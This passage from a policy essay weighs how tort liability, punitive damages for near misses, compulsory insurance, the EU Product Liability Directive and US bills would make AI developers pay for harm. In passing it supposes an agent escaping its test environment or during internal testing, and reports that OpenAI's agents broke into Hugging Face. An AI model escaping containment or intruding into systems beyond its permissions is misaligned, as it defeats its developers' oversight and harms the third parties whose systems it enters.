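Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program, although the comprehensive one would prevent another $1.8 billion of expected damage for $190 million. Negligence does better if courts require the advanced program, because that would cost the developer $50 million, less than the $60 million it would expect to pay with the basic one. But if courts require the comprehensive program, the developer chooses the basic one and risks being held liable. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt even the comprehensive program, but his own numbers do not support this. Negligence works near bankruptcy only if reasonable care costs less than the developer expects to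 lose without it.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examined which developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most cover any company can buy. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, that smaller AI startups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money. He put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. The company has since filed to sell shares to the public, which should make such a sum easier to raise. For the richest developers, inability to pay is now mostly a problem for disasters costing hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

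### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's answer to bankruptcy is to charge the developer for a catastrophe while it can still pay. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives a formula for the punitive award S to one victim:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm, at the time of release, from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.
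- CP is the victim's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total harm that the developer could expect to compensate.
- EP measures how far precautions against this kind of accident also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the expected harm from the accident also halves the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If it reduces that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of this measure over all the accidents that the developer could compensate.

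In an invented example, a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so N is $10 million. It also has a 1 in 100 chance of a related near miss that does $50 million of damage. CP is $50 million and CT is 1% of that, or $500,000, so CP/CT is 100. There is only one kind of accident, so EP and EA are equal. The award is $10 million × 100, or $1 billion. Before release, the developer has a 1 in 100 chance of paying it, so its expected payment is $10 million, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe.

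The result depends on what CT means. Weil defines it as expected harm, but later in the same post he says that estimating it is a matter of how much harm the system "has actually done". On the second reading, CT would be $50 million and the award $10 million. The developer's expected cost would be $100,000, a hundredth of what the argument requires.

Suppose there are two kinds of near miss, each with a 1 in 100 chance and $50 million of damage. In one, an agent breaks out of its test environment, and EP is 1. In the other, a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and EP is 0.2. If both had the same EP, each award would be $500 million. But because precautions against bad advice do little to prevent a catastrophe, the award is about $833 million for the escape and about $167 million for the medical advice.

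However, EP/EA only divides the money between cases. If bad medical advice were the only kind of near miss, EP and EA would both be 0.2, and the award would return to $1 billion. Making the errors rarer would not help the developer much, since halving their probability would double the award. But eliminating them would end its punitive damages, even though most of the catastrophic risk would remain.

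Weil accepts that the scheme would do little if a catastrophe came without smaller accidents first, or if developers expected few such accidents. He hopes that compulsory insurance would help by giving the insurer, a more cautious company, a say in the decision.

The award can also become too large to pay. If the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the award for the near miss would be $100 billion, and Weil told Filan that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which has an expected harm of $80 billion as calculated earlier, would require an award of $8 trillion. Weil's method therefore makes damages collectable for moderate risks but not for the most extreme ones.

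US law would also have to change. Courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Legislatures could drop that requirement, but they could not remove the constitutional limit on how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the invented example is 20 times. However, the Court has also let courts consider the harm that the conduct was likely to cause.

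Trout objected in 2024 that juries would have to guess at the link between an accident and a catastrophe, and that developers might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety. In the example, a jury that put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would award $10 billion instead of $1 billion. Weil had already told Filan that juries' errors matter little if the errors are unbiased and awards roughly track the risk, since developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. He has also argued, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), that every policy for reducing catastrophic risk requires some estimate of that risk. But awards could be right on average and still fail to track the risk. If juries awarded the same sum whether or not a developer had made its model safer, the developer would gain nothing from making it safer.

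Ramakrishnan's point about information is harder to answer. A company that investigates its product's dangers creates evidence that it knew about them, which can expose it to punitive damages. Weil's formula could make this worse, because N depends on what the developer knew or should have known, and he suggests estimating it from safety evaluations. The "should have known" standard would cover developers that avoid testing, but a court would have to guess what the missing tests would have found.

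Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability might even favor a riskier release. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, victims of a cyberattack will struggle to prove that the attacker used it, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs of how people use it. Under negligence, a careless release at least counts against the developer. Ramakrishnan concludes that neither rule is enough and that the government or neutral experts should check developers' safety work in advance.

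Compulsory insurance could make developers pay for near misses early, through their premiums, but only where insurers may pay punitive damages. Delaware allows this, but California and New York generally do not. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, premiums would therefore probably not include the cost of the punitive damages in Weil's scheme. A developer would have to pay those damages itself, which keeps the penalty on the responsible company but limits it to what the company owns.

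### Insurers in place of auditors

Under several recent American bills, licensed private auditors would check AI developers' safety, and the developer would usually choose and pay the auditor. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares these auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had a reason to be lenient because the companies whose securities they rated could switch to another agency. The government could revoke a lenient auditor's license, but to recognize leniency it would need the expertise that it relies on the auditors to provide.

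He would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. Insurers have a reason to estimate risk accurately, because they have to pay the claims if they underestimate it and lose customers if they overestimate it. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers can pay, which it could do without judging whether a model is safe. Insurers would price yearly policies from a developer's computing power, safety evaluations and release plans, and reassess after a major change, such as a new frontier training run. They would charge more if they could not tell how dangerous a model was, so developers would have a reason to let them examine it. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry about information, although whatever a developer shows its insurer might still reach a victim's lawyers.

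Developers would still choose and pay their insurers, and a cheap policy would attract them as much as a lenient auditor would. Insurers' conflict of interest is smaller because their own money is at risk, but claims can arrive years after a policy is sold. Trout notes that underwriters may underprice such risks to win business and leave the losses to their successors.

Weil admits that premiums are unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks, because the insurer, like the developer, would be unable to pay for all the harm. In the invented example, an insurer with $20 billion at stake would charge about $200,000 to cover a catastrophe whose expected harm is $10 million. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the extreme risks. He also expects the precautions that reduce ordinary claims, such as better containment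 and protection against theft of the model, to make catastrophes less likely. That is plausible for those precautions, but many of the risks insurers now cover are false answers and copyright disputes, and preventing those does little to contain a dangerous model.

In 2024, Trout proposed a different combination for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable up to a cap, and victims could sue only the developer. This would reduce litigation and let insurers concentrate their capacity on a few companies. He argued that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. Weil would welcome that reduction, writing that the system is working if a developer must slow down because it cannot afford the premium. They disagree partly about whether AI's benefits to the public justify keeping risky development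 affordable. Trout's cap also has a practical problem, because $200 billion is ten times the most cover he later thought any company could buy.

### Where insurers have reduced harm

Trout asks when insurers prevent enough harm to outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. He expects them to help most with rare, large accidents that hurt third parties, because bystanders, unlike customers, cannot respond to a dangerous product by no longer buying it. His employer, AIUC, would gain from compulsory insurance, although he says the company did not fund the study.

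Trout and Weil support compulsory insurance for different reasons. Weil wants insurers' capital to cover court judgments that developers could not pay. Trout thinks insurers can add little to the assets of the largest developers, and is more concerned about competition and overconfidence. He argues that the company that builds the most powerful agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, and that it is also unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily.

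Weil's favorite precedent comes from fire insurance. In 1894 fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment, because they paid when buildings burned down. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark now appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. But much of the harm from AI could fall on people who never bought it.

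Car insurers have a good record of making vehicles safer and a mixed record of making drivers more careful. They ran crash tests long before the federal government did, fund a research institute that rates cars, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. But Trout also cites research by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. The gains came from testing and monitoring rather than from selling cover alone.

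The most direct evidence on judgment-proof companies comes from environmental law. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's study of drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes when firms could otherwise escape paying for damage by going bankrupt. This supports an insurance mandate for small AI developers more than for those worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Researchers whom Trout cites found that cyber insurers sometimes help clients avoid liability by hiring lawyers who hide damaging information, which leaves the underlying danger in place or increases it. Trout thinks clear, strict liability would help, because a company would then gain less from hiding evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan instead expects strict liability to give companies more reason to hide evidence that their product caused the harm. Both could be right, because they are talking about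 different evidence. The better rule depends partly on whether carelessness or causation is easier to hide. Trout's argument is stronger for a model on the developer's own servers, where the logs make causation easier to prove, while Ramakrishnan's is stronger for a model that anyone can download.

Trout's preferred mandate would cover only catastrophes. It would encourage developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, and would not let them use captives instead. His model is the nuclear industry, where the operators' mutual now uses safety inspections to set premiums. But before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators already had liability insurance from a company that inspected their plants. Since 1975, the law had also required them to share the cost of one another's largest accidents, much as Weil suggests for AI developers. Those payments would be due only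 after an accident, and the operators did not set up their mutual and its inspection body until after Three Mile Island.

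## How do EU and US laws assign liability for AI harm?

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will make software producers pay for certain harm from defective products, even if they took reasonable care. This is part of what Weil wants from American courts. The directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. American lawmakers have mostly considered independent audits or limits on liability instead.

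### How the Product Liability Directive reaches AI

The old directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one lists software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its recitals (explanatory notes before the articles) name AI systems. But information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim over an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be harder to classify, because the AI system is a product but its developer could argue that the answer is only information.

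The injured person has to prove the damage, a defect, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. This liability is narrower than Weil's proposed strict liability, which would not require a defect. But warnings do not excuse an otherwise defective product, and a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm that behavior causes.

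Suppose a Dutch company sells a care robot that runs on an American developer's model, and a fault in the model makes the robot drop a patient. The patient can sue both companies, and each can be liable for the full amount. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorized representative is liable too. A developer that offers software directly from abroad may have neither, unless it sells through a European subsidiary.

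Contracts cannot exclude this liability, and national laws cannot cap it. A European version of Trout's proposed cap would therefore conflict with the Directive, at least for the kinds of damage the Directive covers.

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. They lose this defense for software they still control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A developer is therefore liable if an update makes a safe model dangerous, if the model learns dangerous behavior after release, or if the developer fails to supply a necessary safety update. A hacker's involvement does not reduce what the developer owes, but a user who carelessly ignores an available update may receive less compensation. The right to compensation normally expires after ten years, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear.

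### Evidence and the undiscoverable defect

An injured person rarely has access to a developer's test results or logs. Once the claim is plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. The order can include documents that the defendant has to compile from scratch.

The court must then presume a defect in any of these situations:

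- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

The second rule partly addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that companies will avoid creating evidence against themselves, because a product without legally required logs breaks a safety rule. The second rule will have less effect at first because the EU has delayed a core part of its AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

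If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes the causal link. In cases too complex for ordinary proof, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or the link, is likely. According to the recitals, claimants need not explain how an AI system works internally. This would help with one of Weil's two problems, that nobody can trace what happened inside the model. The defendant can rebut every presumption. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland and Sweden plan to set a lower threshold for complex cases, which may conflict with the Directive.

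Weil's other problem, failures that nobody knew how to predict, remains. A manufacturer owes nothing if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available, not just its own, could not have revealed the defect. The test covers the whole time the product is under the manufacturer's control, so a weakness researchers discover after release counts against a developer that can still fix it.

For AI, the success of the defense depends largely on how specifically courts define the defect. Developers know that language models invent facts and that users can get around safeguards, so the defense will rarely succeed if courts treat a general weakness like these as the defect. Developers could use it often if courts define the defect as the specific failure, since they may not have known about the prompt that caused a particular accident.

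Member states may remove the defense by keeping older laws that exclude it, or by excluding it for specific categories of products if the public interest justifies this. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defense, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The same AI failure could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany. A government could also try to remove the defense for only the most capable AI models.

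### Open-source models and insurance

The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's code into its product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the code. Supply can be commercial even when the software is free. A company that publishes a free model to attract customers to its paid services would probably not qualify for the exemption, although courts will have to decide. Even if the exemption did not apply, victims would have to prove that an attacker used that particular model, which Ramakrishnan describes as difficult.

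Manufacturers do not have to buy insurance. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance. Governments may set up funds for the victims of insolvent companies.

### Which countries are ready

In May 2026, the European Union corrected the new directive's starting date. The original text covered products placed on the market after December 9, and the old directive covered those placed before that date, so neither applied to products placed on the market that day. AI systems already on the market stay under the old rules unless an update or their own learning changes them so much that they count as new products.

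National parliaments also have to write the Directive into their own law by December 9. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Reed Smith counted twelve more countries with drafts, with Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia furthest along. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

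Delay in passing the national law matters because an injured person cannot sue a company on the basis of a directive alone. Until that law exists, courts can interpret the old law in line with the Directive only as far as the old law's wording allows. People who lose out because of the delay may have a claim against the state.

### Three cases

If an AI-guided surgical robot injures a patient after a software update, the patient has a strong claim, since the Directive covers physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, and the manufacturer cannot argue that the fault arose after the sale. If the surgeon also made a mistake, the manufacturer still owes the patient the full amount. The claim includes medical costs and lost income, but compensation for pain depends on national law. An insurer that has already paid the patient's costs can sue in the patient's place.

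If an AI agent deletes a family's photographs, the family could bring even a small claim, because the Directive covers the destruction of private data and no longer applies the old €500 deductible for property damage. But the family may win very little. If a backup exists, there may be no financial loss. If the photographs are gone for good, their value is mostly sentimental, and national law decides whether to compensate for that. A photographer who also used the pictures for work could not claim for them, because the Directive excludes data with any professional use.

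The Directive does not cover the loss that insurers fear most, in which a failure in one widely used model halts thousands of businesses. Only natural persons can claim, so companies cannot. Self-employed people can, but not for an interruption alone, because lost revenue is a pure economic loss and does not trigger liability. The Directive also excludes property used only for work and business data. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. The Directive would not change that, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

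Hospital patients injured by the same failure could sue under the Directive, but the businesses would have to rely on their contracts and national law. The businesses' own insurance might cover the interruption, but their insurers could not recover the money from the developer under the Directive. The Directive therefore gives developers little reason to prevent such interruptions.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

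In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. The Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination, so an applicant rejected by a company's hiring tool because of her ethnic origin has to use national law. She may have to prove both that someone was careless and that the carelessness affected the result.

The proposal would have made this easier in two ways. First, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused. Second, the court could have presumed that a relevant fault caused the tool's output if the applicant proved the fault, showed that it had probably influenced the output, and proved that the output harmed her. For AI systems that were not high-risk, this second presumption would have applied only if the court found the causal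 link excessively difficult to prove.

The proposal did not include strict liability or compulsory insurance, though the Commission would have considered both in a review five years after the deadline for national laws. The European Parliament had asked for much stronger rules in 2020, with strict liability for operators of high-risk AI and a duty to insure. Parliament would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses, shared among all the victims of the same incident. Those caps would have made the risk easier to insure but left the victims of a large accident with very little.

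The Commission withdrew its proposed directive in 2025. Stanciuc connects this to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In a parliamentary debate on October 22, 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela instead said that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

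Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want to bring back liability rules. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, argues that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replies that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that Europe has to develop AI if it wants to shape global rules. Her argument is more about the amount of regulation than about who should pay for an injury. The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly, since Axel Voss, a German conservative, has proposed an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements.

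Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new act to cover the testing and development of AI. This would fill a gap in the Product Liability Directive, which lets a developer avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. An agent that escaped during internal testing could harm people without making its developer liable under the Directive. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the Directive in any case, because only natural persons can.

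National law now has to deal with these cases, along with discrimination, business losses and careless use of AI by companies that did not make it. The results will vary by country. French law compensates financial loss caused by another person's fault fairly broadly, while German tort law generally does not protect purely financial interests. The withdrawn directive would have helped a French business prove its case, but it would not have given a German business a claim.

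### American bills

In the United States, state tort law decides most claims over AI harm. Most states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so businesses halted by the failure of a shared model would often depend on their contracts there too. Whether AI counts as a product is less settled than in the EU. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, but only over its app's design, not the ideas its chatbots expressed.

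Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and cosponsors from both parties introduced the main federal bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer and include incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The largest frontier developers would have to hire licensed auditors, who would report to federal overseers. The audits would not determine who pays for an accident, but a developer that ignored an auditor's warning would find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care.

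OpenAI supports the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill does not require insurance, but Weil argues that Congress could amend it to do so. In late August a House Democrat was still pressing for a September committee session on the bill, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17.

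California's SB 813 would have given developers a shield against tort claims if they met the safety standards of a private organization accredited by the state attorney general. They would not have had to buy insurance. Weil objects that a shield gives developers a reason to do only what earns it. A developer that took a cheap precaution not mentioned in the standards would save nothing in damages. The bill failed in the 2026 session.

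Connecticut enacted a milder version in spring 2026. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five private organizations to certify AI companies during a multi-year pilot. Certification will help a company defend itself in court, but a careless developer can still lose. Certification does not require insurance.

Illinois SB 3444, which OpenAI backed, would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must have published safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would not have to carry insurance. A developer whose ordinary carelessness caused $900 million in property damage could owe all of it, but it could owe nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion. Weil's punitive damages would instead increase what a developer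 owes as the stakes rise. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's support for the bill.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, has drafted a model bill that would make developers strictly liable. The bill has no legal force unless a legislature passes it. Strict liability does not require developers to carry insurance, so victims could still go uncompensated if a developer lacks the assets to pay damages.
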